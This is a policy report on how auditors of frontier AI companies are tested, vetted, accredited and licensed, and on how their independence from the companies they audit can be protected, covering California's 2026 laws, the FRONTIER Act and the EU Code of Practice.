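Other parts of the guidance would make good practical exercises. An examiner could give candidates transcripts in which the model found the answers online, or an AI grader marked correct answers wrong, and ask how far the score can be trusted. The guidance recommends reading transcripts, especially of failed or strange runs, and checking AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that the company serving a model may run a degraded version, so that the evaluator unknowingly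 tests something weaker than the product.

But the guidance covers only automated tests, and mainly existing tests of what a model can do. It leaves out much of a frontier audit: attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, measurements of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and the interpretation of results. The network also leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

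The objection is therefore stronger against some certificates than others. Examiners can already check whether someone runs a standard test competently and reports it honestly, but they have no sound basis for certifying that someone can determine whether a frontier model is safe. In the disputed areas, they could still ask candidates to explain why a particular result does not justify a company's claim, which requires understanding the problems that Reuel and Mallen describe.

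### Whether two auditors reach the same conclusion

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different people reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Brundage and colleagues include it among the measures of audit quality that funders should track. It is useful when nobody knows the right answer. If two auditors disagree about whether a company meets a standard, at least one of them is wrong or the standard is too vague.

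The obvious measure, the percentage of judgements on which two auditors agree, can be misleading. Suppose that two auditors each review the same 100 safety controls, and each passes 90 and fails ten. They agree on 86 of them, which sounds good. But if they had failed ten controls each at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

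Here kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two auditors agreed on only three failed controls. A company would receive a very different list of problems depending on which auditor it hired.

Kim and colleagues asked six experienced practitioners about their assessment method, and three thought that errors could arise from assessors' differing skills or inconsistent judgements. Vague wording in the method could contribute to this. Assessors grade each aspect of a system at one of four levels, and in one published example the top two differ mainly in whether there is "some room for improvement", which a strict assessor can nearly always find. Training assessors on shared examples would help, as would replacing such phrases with observable criteria, such as whether the team has written approval from the department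 that will use the system.

High agreement doesn't prove competence, though, because two auditors who took the same course may miss the same problems. Giving both auditors the same file also doesn't test whether they would have asked for the right documents. To test that, a second auditor has to repeat the work with the same access, which Brundage and colleagues suggest as a way for an oversight body to inspect audits. Repeating a whole audit would double the staff time it takes, and qualified staff are scarce, so an inspector would probably have to repeat only a few important parts, chosen after the first auditor had finished.

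### Vetting

Evaluators may see unreleased models, security weaknesses and instructions for dangerous experiments, so companies and governments need to know whether they are trustworthy as well as competent. Evaluators told NPR that there are no standards for how they work with AI companies, so each company and evaluator must agree on vetting themselves. The times in the table are rough estimates based on ordinary employment and government vetting, and an AI company could be faster or slower.

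| Step | What it involves | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Compare the person with official documents and confirm their right to do the work | A day or two |
| Background check | Confirm past jobs and qualifications, search criminal records and sanctions lists, contact referees | A few days to several weeks |
| Confidentiality terms | Agree what the evaluator may see, keep, discuss and publish | Days for a standard contract, weeks or months for a negotiated one |
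| Preparation for dangerous information | Teach the handling rules, restrict access and set up secure storage | Days, or weeks if the team needs new facilities |
| Security clearance, if the work involves government secrets | A government investigates the person's history, finances and foreign contacts | Several months, sometimes most of a year |

The identity check matters more for people who will work remotely, because an impostor could get hired under someone else's name and then copy confidential files. The background check takes longest for people who have lived in several countries, as many AI researchers have. It can reveal a false qualification or a fraud conviction, but it doesn't reliably predict whether an honest person will later leak something. It will also show previous jobs at AI companies, which matter more for the evaluator's independence than for security.

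Confidentiality terms can limit the damage if vetting fails. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a restrictive agreement. This protects the company, but the rest of the team must then rely on colleagues' accounts of evidence they can't see. The lead auditor should have access, because they are responsible for the audit's conclusions and need to be able to check them.

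Most audits of AI companies shouldn't require a security clearance, because a company's trade secrets are not government secrets. But an evaluator would need one to compare a model's answers with classified information about nuclear weapons, for example. In the United States, a government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor anyone seeking a clearance, and applicants normally have to be citizens. METR's ability to hire foreign researchers on H-1B visas therefore does little to increase the number of people who can do classified work.

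Dangerous information needs care even when it is unclassified. Brundage and colleagues warn that biosecurity test questions and answer keys may contain details that nobody should publish widely. A sensible team would give them only to the people who write, run or grade the test, and keep them off ordinary laptops and shared drives. It would also decide beforehand who will review the report for harmful details. In cybersecurity, an evaluator who discovers that a model can break into a widely used program has a working method of attack, and should tell the program's maker privately and allow time for a fix before publishing. METR's two security incidents in August showed that evaluators are also targets.

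Several of these steps can run at the same time, so a team that doesn't need clearance might be ready in about a month. That is still too slow for much of the current work. Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do. People who start their vetting when the notice arrives may miss the whole test. Evaluators could keep a pool of staff who have already passed the checks, and companies could agree to accept one another's results so that a METR researcher needn't repeat the process at each one. An outside body could run the checks for all the companies, which would also make it harder for a company to reject a critical evaluator on vague security grounds.

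## Accreditation and licensing of auditing organisations

Vetting individual evaluators doesn't show whether the organisation that employs them does good work. A firm can send an expert to the first meeting and leave the audit to trainees, or soften a finding to keep a client. Accreditation and licensing give an outside body the power to check a firm's work and penalise the firm. The difference between them is mainly legal. Firms can usually operate without accreditation, though careful customers may avoid them, but they can't lawfully do work that requires a licence unless they have one.

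### The chain of trust

A customer who relies on a certificate depends on a standard, an auditor that checks companies against it, and an accreditor that checks the auditor. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that people will always doubt an auditor's impartiality when the audited company pays, which is why accreditors need to oversee the audit firms.

The most developed accreditation chain for AI begins with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, published in December 2023. An organisation must make named people responsible, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier interviews staff and samples records, then issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

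ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems. It builds on a general standard for certifiers of management systems, which forbids them to sell clients advice on building the system they will certify, and adds requirements on what the audit team must know about AI and how to calculate the length of an audit. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check the certifiers. They read a certifier's files, watch its auditors at work and can suspend or withdraw its accreditation.

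Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, a certifier accredited by ANAB, had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. A customer can therefore trace Anthropic's claim to a body with no stake in selling Claude. But the certificate covers how Anthropic manages AI, and neither Schellman nor ANAB has vouched for the safety of any Claude model. In principle, a company could assess a serious risk, record its reasons for accepting it, release a dangerous model and keep its certificate. Accreditation can't fix this gap in the standard, because accreditors only check whether certifiers apply the standard properly.

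Desai describes a newer offering from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security, with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. State boards license the accountants, and other accountants review their firms' work. AIUC-1 is very new and has no comparable history of oversight. AIUC has a reason to keep its tests strict, because weak tests would lead to more insurance claims, but it also gains when more companies want the certificate.

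### Four ways to oversee AI auditors

The usual model for a body that inspects auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with it. It writes auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years, and can fine firms or bar them from auditing these companies. Its inspectors select audits and read the files to see whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion.

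The best argument for an AI version is that it would judge the audit work itself, whereas a licensing office mostly sees plans and CVs. By the earlier estimate, full audits of six companies twice a year would take 150 staff, so repeating a tenth of the work would take only about 15 inspectors. But they would have to be at least as skilled as the auditors, and they couldn't start until there were audits to inspect and a standard to judge them against.

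In June 2025 Fathom proposed that governments license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that would test whether AI companies meet specified safety criteria. The Foundation for American Innovation traces the idea to "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in April 2023. In such a market, the government decides what result it wants, and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way of achieving it.

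Licensing private verifiers could attract former AI company engineers and insurance veterans who might never join a government agency. Verifiers could also adopt better tests without waiting for a new law, and customers could compare their track records. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue might otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. If companies still choose their verifiers, a licence counters that temptation only when losing the licence is both more likely and more damaging than losing a client.

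A **public register** is the easiest design to set up, because the government doesn't have to judge auditors' competence before they start work. Customers can see who is in the market and what methods they claim to use, employees have somewhere to report misconduct, and the government can remove fraudulent auditors. However, customers may mistake registration for approval.

In a government inspectorate, public employees do the audits, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. These inspectors don't depend on the companies they audit for business. A law could give them the right to enter a company and demand records, and they could compare a model's answers with classified information. Inspectors who see every company could also notice a fault that several companies share. The UK AI Security Institute comes closest to such an inspectorate,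 although it has mostly relied on developers' cooperation.

Recruitment is the main difficulty. An inspectorate would need all 150 people in the estimate above, and ordinary US federal pay is capped at about $200,000, well below METR's lowest advertised technical salary. A government that wanted inspectors soon would probably have to hire them from the groups it hoped to supplement.

### Who is qualified under each measure

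Legislators have mostly chosen licensing and registration. The table compares the main measures.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who counts as qualified | What a bad auditor risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Law; registration compulsory from 2029 | Anyone who registers, provided the audit team has the skills the job needs | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
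| California SB 813 | Law; voluntary | An auditor the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks | Suspension or loss of designation |
| California's November report | Recommendation | A licensed IVO with enough independence and technical expertise | Loss of licence |
| FRONTIER Act: compliance auditor | Bill | A third party with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety | No licence to lose |
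| FRONTIER Act: IVO | Bill | A body whose independence from the AI industry and assessment plan satisfy the Commerce Department | Loss of licence; lawsuits only for wilful misconduct |
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that signed it | An evaluator with expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate security | No licence to lose |

None of these measures requires an auditor to pass a practical test. An agency could add one when it writes the detailed rules, but as the texts stand, officials will judge competence mainly from documents.

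### California's two laws

Governor Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes them as two tiers, with a compulsory register for auditors and a voluntary state credential above it.

The register law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires an auditor to give the state its contact details, any accreditations it holds, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The auditor may redact trade secrets. The state doesn't have to check that the methods work before it issues a registration number, and it must publish a warning that registration is not an endorsement. If someone later complains, the state can investigate and, after giving the auditor a chance to fix or contest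 the problem, remove it from the register. From 2029, removal would bar the auditor from covered audits, because nobody may offer, sell or conduct one without registering.

A covered audit is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A firm checking whether OpenAI follows the safety framework that California requires it to publish would probably have to register, but METR probably wouldn't have to register just to measure how well a new model writes software. The register will therefore omit some of the most capable evaluators, and its total will undercount the field.

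The law treats licensed accountants separately, counting them as meeting its independence and competence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. Complaints against them go to the California Board of Accountancy. Those standards include a duty of competence, but the board's investigators have spent their careers on accounts and may struggle to tell whether an accounting firm tested a model properly. Large accounting firms are also among the most likely new entrants to this market.

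The legislature softened the employment rules before passing the law. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law prohibits individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. It also bars anyone from an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. The change makes auditing less of a career risk, which helps the supply of auditors, but it also lets them apply for a job with the client as soon as they finish the audit.

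The other law, whose full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to set criteria for designating IVOs. Applicants will submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The state must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage their conflicts of interest and stay free of the audited company's control. An IVO may charge market rates, but its pay can't depend on the result.

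When the state writes its procedures for suspending an IVO, it must consider grounds including false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and "lapses in cybersecurity". The wording of those procedures will matter for security incidents like those METR disclosed in August, because if officials punish every disclosed incident, evaluators will learn not to disclose them.

Companies do not have to hire an IVO, but the law gives them a mild incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined the system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq notes that the exact meaning is unclear, but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

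Governor Newsom brought the deadlines forward on 18 September. California must now publish its IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Mondaq lists the December deadline for the register but elsewhere gives May 2027, so December is the safer date to plan around.

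### The November report and other states

The same order asked for recommendations on going further. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. It recommends making outside verification compulsory for large developers. Licensed IVOs would turn state standards into tests, assess the models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings.

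CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical expertise. The report also recommends that California consider having officials assign auditors to AI companies, so that the companies no longer hire their own. This would do more than any conflict-of-interest rule to stop auditors from competing for clients by being lenient, although officials would need to know each IVO's strengths well enough to match it with the right company.

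These are only recommendations, and legislators can't introduce bills based on them until they return to Sacramento on 7 December. The report also covers only catastrophic risk. Its coauthors argue that a system of credentialed auditors would later make it easier to test for other harms, such as discrimination or damage to children's mental health. That seems right for the licensing system but much less so for the auditors, since an IVO that is very good at finding cyberweapons may have no expertise in children's mental health.

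Lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards IVOs, according to CNBC. In his September order, Newsom called California's framework for certifying IVOs the first in the nation, which suggests neither of the other two states had a comparable system operating by then.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed licensing proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require every large frontier developer to have a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether the framework is good enough.

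If a company promised in its framework to run one test for biological weapons risk before each release, the compliance auditor would check that the company ran the test. Because the bill also covers internal use, the IVO would ask whether one test is enough if hundreds of employees had been using the model for months before release.

To get a licence, an IVO would submit its methods, its staff's technical qualifications and its plan for keeping up with new technology to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Cybersecurity Dive describes an earlier draft under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have certified IVOs. The introduced version also provides for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences. An IVO could subcontract specialist work but would remain responsible for the whole assessment. It would report to the government and the company at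 the same time, at least every six months.

The revocation rules are unusually strict. An independent verification organisation (IVO) would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe. In the second case, it could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to carry out. This exception gives IVOs a powerful reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to recommend dozens of marginal fixes so that they can claim to have warned about any later failure.

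Injured people would have little recourse against a careless IVO. The bill would make licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Fathom argues that open-ended liability discourages people from becoming evaluators, and Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation start-up, has called legal protection one of the most useful things legislation could provide. But an understaffed auditor is most likely to fail through ordinary negligence, and the only penalty the bill leaves for that is losing the licence. A narrower immunity, perhaps with a cap on damages and compulsory insurance, would give auditors more reason to be careful.

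The bill allows for a shortage of IVOs. The largest companies would have to retain one within a year of the Under Secretary first licensing an IVO with the capacity to take on work. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027 and the Under Secretary issued that licence as soon as the 180 days for writing the rules ended, companies would have until about the end of June 2028. If no such IVO were ever licensed, the duty would never begin. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were.

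Six House members from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The EU Code of Practice

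The European Union's code for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused. For models that could pose systemic risks, the code requires signatories to use qualified independent external evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed.

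The evaluators need no licence. Under the code, they must know the risk in question, have the skill and experience to test models, protect their information properly and agree to keep commercial secrets. The developer decides whether a candidate meets these requirements. A bad evaluator risks its reputation and future contracts, but only the developer answers to the EU's AI Office, which can question its choice of evaluator. Fines under the AI Act for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

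The code also allows a developer that can't find an external evaluator to go ahead without one, provided it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could exploit it by offering poor pay or intrusive contract terms, attracting no qualified applicants and truthfully reporting that it had found nobody. The AI Office would need to check the terms of the call as well as the number of replies. Basic vetting of an evaluator may also take about 20 working days, so a call that opens a month before release is probably too late.

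### Whether checking the auditors improves audits

The best evidence on whether inspecting auditors improves their work comes from financial auditing. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, could inspect some of these auditors but not others, because some governments, including China's, refused to let its inspectors in. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections became possible, which makes it more likely that the prospect of inspection caused the difference.

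*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings once a company's auditor had come under the inspection regime, apparently because investors trusted the figures more. This is good evidence that oversight can work, though both studies rely on indirect measures because nobody can directly observe how many errors an audit missed.

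Oversight hasn't made financial audits reliably good. The PCAOB reported that in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors choose many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, the profession by then had detailed standards, hundreds of thousands of trained people and two decades of inspections. An AI oversight body would have none of those advantages in its first years, so it would be unwise to expect effects as large as those in finance.

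The scandal over Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, shows how oversight can fail even when every level of it is in place. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. Europe had safety requirements for implants. TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system under those requirements, and the German authorities oversaw TÜV.

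According to the European Court of Justice in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the certifier TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit beforehand, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits. Purchase records might have exposed the fraud, because the company was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

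The court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. TÜV has maintained that PIP deceived it too, although a Paris appeals court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV may have done roughly what the rules of the time required. If so, an accreditor that only checked whether TÜV followed the rules would have found little wrong.

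An AI company could deceive an auditor just as easily in an announced audit, by providing a model with stronger safeguards than customers get. To guard against this, auditors could test the model without warning through an ordinary customer account, the equivalent of testing an implant from a hospital shelf. They could also compare the company's computing bills with the training runs it has disclosed, just as checking PIP's purchases might have revealed the missing gel. Any licensing body that writes rules for AI auditors should require both checks. In 2017 the EU passed rules requiring surprise audits of medical device makers at least once every five years, which would be far too infrequent for a company that releases a new model every few months.

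### Whether accreditation would shrink the supply

New oversight can lead small firms to leave a market. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 reforms that created the PCAOB. The firms that left were generally worse than those that stayed, and their former clients seem to have got better audits from their new auditors. But finance had plenty of competent auditors to take over the work, whereas few people could replace an AI evaluator like METR if it decided that a licence wasn't worth the trouble.

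Medical devices are a closer comparison. After the PIP scandal, the EU made certifiers apply again under much tougher rules. More than 50 had operated under the old system, but only about 20 had qualified when the new rules took effect in May 2021. Manufacturers couldn't get certificates in time, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for existing devices to 2027 and 2028. The tougher checks may well have been right, but legislators had set deadlines for manufacturers without making sure enough certifiers would be ready. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of this mistake because its deadlines start to run only when an IVO is available, but one IVO with room for one client would be enough to start them for everybody.

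Fees could also drive small evaluators away. The state agency that will run California's register estimated that it would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That estimate was for an earlier version of the bill. The final law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the system. If 100 auditors had to cover $5 million, each would pay $50,000 a year. An accounting firm could easily afford this, but it might deter a two-person biosecurity group. Basing the fee on revenue would solve most of the problem.

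### Whether it would freeze immature methods

At a committee hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the register "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. Bennett warned that it would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust, according to Citizen Portal. The Chamber represents companies that might face audits, but AI researchers have made a similar point about the science. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that the bill was a good first step and that businesses couldn't work without audited accounts.

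A register does little to stop auditing methods from changing, since auditors still choose their own. The Chamber's warning about quality is harder to answer, because a public list with official numbers could make a poor auditor look credible, even with a state disclaimer.

Licensing carries a larger risk of locking in the wrong methods, because officials who must approve an applicant's tests will find it easiest to approve familiar ones. The FRONTIER Act's rule on obsolete methods counters this tendency, and SB 813 requires the state to review its criteria regularly. But the federal bill would also have IVOs judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and there is no accepted method for calculating either. Until there is, regulators would do better to base licences on how auditors gather evidence and report uncertainty than on a verdict of "acceptable".

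Compulsory audits can also lead companies to do the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement, assessors find it harder to get support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator behind AB 1405, argues instead that strong legal requirements can prevent tests done only for show. Both effects are plausible, because a mandate may make companies that already wanted a serious audit less cooperative but will also force those that wanted none to give auditors some access.

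### Whether industry would capture the system

AI companies already have considerable influence over these systems. SB 813 requires the state to form working groups on its standards that include engineers from competing AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed both California laws, and an OpenAI executive lobbied for the IVO provision in the FRONTIER Act. Fathom helped draft that bill, which would turn Fathom's own idea into law. Hadfield, who wrote the "regulatory markets" proposal with an Anthropic executive, was one of the four experts behind California's November report.

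The published criteria therefore deserve close reading, particularly for requirements that only the largest audit firms can meet or that let the companies avoid a kind of test they would find awkward. None of this proves that the rules are weak. Regulators need engineers who know how training works, and a company may support licensing because it expects to pass or prefers one national system to fifty state ones.

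Even a fairly strong regulator can have its inspection plans leaked. In the 2010s the accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the regulator planned to inspect, then reworked some of those files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle a case that also covered cheating on training exams. An AI inspectorate would recruit from the same small pool of people as the auditors and developers, so leaks would be a constant risk. The inspectorate could reduce the damage by waiting until the last minute to choose which audits to inspect and collecting the files the same day.

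### Tiered and provisional accreditation

Accrediting organisations for particular kinds of audit work would remove much of the supply problem. Laboratories are already accredited this way, for particular tests, and can't claim accreditation for others. An AI accreditor could approve SecureBio for biological risks and METR for loss of control without requiring either to employ experts in corporate governance. A larger firm could be accredited to lead audits and assemble the team. The FRONTIER Act's subcontracting rules would allow such teams, although subcontractors would have to meet the same requirements on staff qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality as the IVO that hired them.

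An early version of SB 813 provided for minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California State Assembly, but these tiers applied to AI systems, not auditors. The final law does not include them.

New organisations could start with a provisional licence. In its first year, for example, an organisation might work on one subject under a fully licensed lead auditor, while an inspector repeated part of its first assessment. If the repeat confirmed the results, the organisation would get a full licence for that subject. This would give start-ups a realistic way to qualify and provide better evidence of competence than the application documents most current measures rely on.

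Provisional licences need a firm expiry date, because a regulator facing a shortage of auditors will be tempted to keep renewing them, just as the EU kept older medical device certificates valid for years longer than planned. A company that hires a provisionally licensed auditor should also have to say so wherever it cites the audit, so that customers don't mistake the provisional licence for a full one.

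## Independence and conflicts of interest

The White House accord and most of the licensing measures call for independent auditors. Accountants, who have spent decades working out what independence means, distinguish two kinds. An auditor is independent in fact if only the evidence influences their conclusion, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would not suspect bias.

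A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could bias an auditor's judgement, whether or not it does. An auditor who owns shares in OpenAI, for example, might still judge its models fairly, but customers can't tell, and auditors are poor judges of their own bias. Accountants' rules therefore concentrate on the appearance of independence by restricting conflicts of interest. Following the rules doesn't guarantee independence in fact, since an auditor with no ties to a company may still be biased by admiration for it.

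Independence has at least four parts, and an evaluator can have some without the others:

- **Financial independence** means that the evaluator's income and savings don't depend on the company or on what the report concludes.
- **Personal independence** means that the evaluator has no close friend, recent job or hoped-for job at the company.
- **Organisational independence** means that the company has no power over the evaluator's managers, staff or budget. A company's internal audit department lacks it, even if it is separate from the product teams.
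- **Editorial independence** means that the evaluator chooses the methods, interprets the results and decides what the report says.

Not taking a fee from the developer protects only part of an evaluator's independence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers control the terms of an assessment whether or not they pay for it, because they hold the models, logs and data. An unpaid evaluator may still have to accept limits on what it can report.

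### Five threats to independence

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, whose code many countries have adopted or adapted, lists five threats to an auditor's independence, and AI evaluators face versions of all five. An accountant who finds one of these threats has to remove its cause, reduce it to an acceptable level or turn down the work.

A **self-interest** threat arises when an auditor stands to gain or lose from the result. For AI evaluators, the gain is often access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind California's register of auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they must watch what they say about a company "because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand and names no one, but METR has disclosed a similar incentive. According to NPR, METR said it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies because it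 works with their unreleased models and uses their products without paying for all the computing power.

**Self-review** means judging work that one helped to do. If Goodfire, which helps OpenAI debug models during training, later had to judge whether that training had made the models safe, it would be assessing its own work. Finding faults doesn't create the same problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that when METR discovered a bug that left some of Anthropic's AI agents unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. METR could properly check the fix, provided that Anthropic's engineers designed it.

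An **advocacy** threat arises when an auditor promotes the client's interests to others. Accenture, for example, supplies embedded evaluators to Anthropic while another part of the firm helps Anthropic sell its AI tools to businesses. A worrying report from the evaluators would make their colleagues' job harder. Evaluators can also be biased against a developer, a bias that the accountants' code was not mainly written to prevent. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "ideological capture" as well as capture by industry. A developer could reasonably object to an auditor who had campaigned to shut it down.

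A **familiarity** threat arises when an evaluator is too close to the client. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some AI company staff, and that some of the people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Embedded evaluators would probably face a greater threat, because they may spend months working beside the people they assess.

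**Intimidation** is pressure that discourages an auditor from following the evidence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) says that researchers who probe AI models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Pressure can also affect the employees an evaluator needs to interview. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reported that OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators at OpenAI will get worse evidence, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

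### How much income may come from one client

An auditor who gets most of their income from one client can't easily afford to lose it. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions typically start to worry when a client provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. If all the clients pay the same amount, the calculation is simple:

**each client's share = 100% ÷ number of clients**

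If all clients pay equal fees, an auditor needs at least seven to keep each client's share of its total fees within a 15% limit, since six would each provide 16.7%. It needs at least ten to meet a 10% limit. If one client pays twice as much as each of the others, the auditor needs at least 13 clients for the 15% limit and 19 for the 10% limit.

A firm that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord would fail both tests, even if all six hired it and paid the same fee. The companies will probably hire different auditors, which would make each auditor more dependent on its clients. If three firms each audited two of the companies and had no other clients, each company would provide half of its auditor's income.

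Auditors can solve this by earning fees from clients other than the frontier AI companies. The table shows the minimum share of fees that would have to come from these other clients, assuming that the frontier AI companies all pay the same. It includes a looser limit of 25% for comparison.

| Frontier AI clients | 10% limit | 15% limit | 25% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 85% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% | 50% |
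| 3 | 70% | 55% | 25% |
| 6 | 40% | 10% | None |

A large accounting firm would easily meet the limit, as would a firm that also audited a hundred hospitals, but a specialist that wanted to examine only frontier models would struggle to meet it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit for this reason, although they don't propose a number.

A firm can pass the test without being independent. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so it would easily have met either limit. But Enron mattered far more to the Houston office that audited it. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen overlooked signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.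 Any limit for AI auditors should therefore apply to the office or unit that does the audit as well as to the whole firm.

The test also misses support other than fees. Suppose a nonprofit evaluator has a budget of $10 million and one developer gives it another $3 million worth of computing power. The developer pays no fees but provides 23% of the evaluator's resources. A sensible rule would count the computing power at its market price.

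A strict limit would also keep out new auditors, because a firm's first client provides all of its fees. The accountants' international code handles excessive dependence on one client in stages. When a listed company provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must disclose this and consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues its opinion. After five such years in a row, it normally has to give up the client. AI regulators could copy this approach and add a temporary upper limit of, say, 25% for established firms. Outside reviewers would be hard to find, though, because they would come from the same small pool as the auditors.

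### Personal ties in a small field

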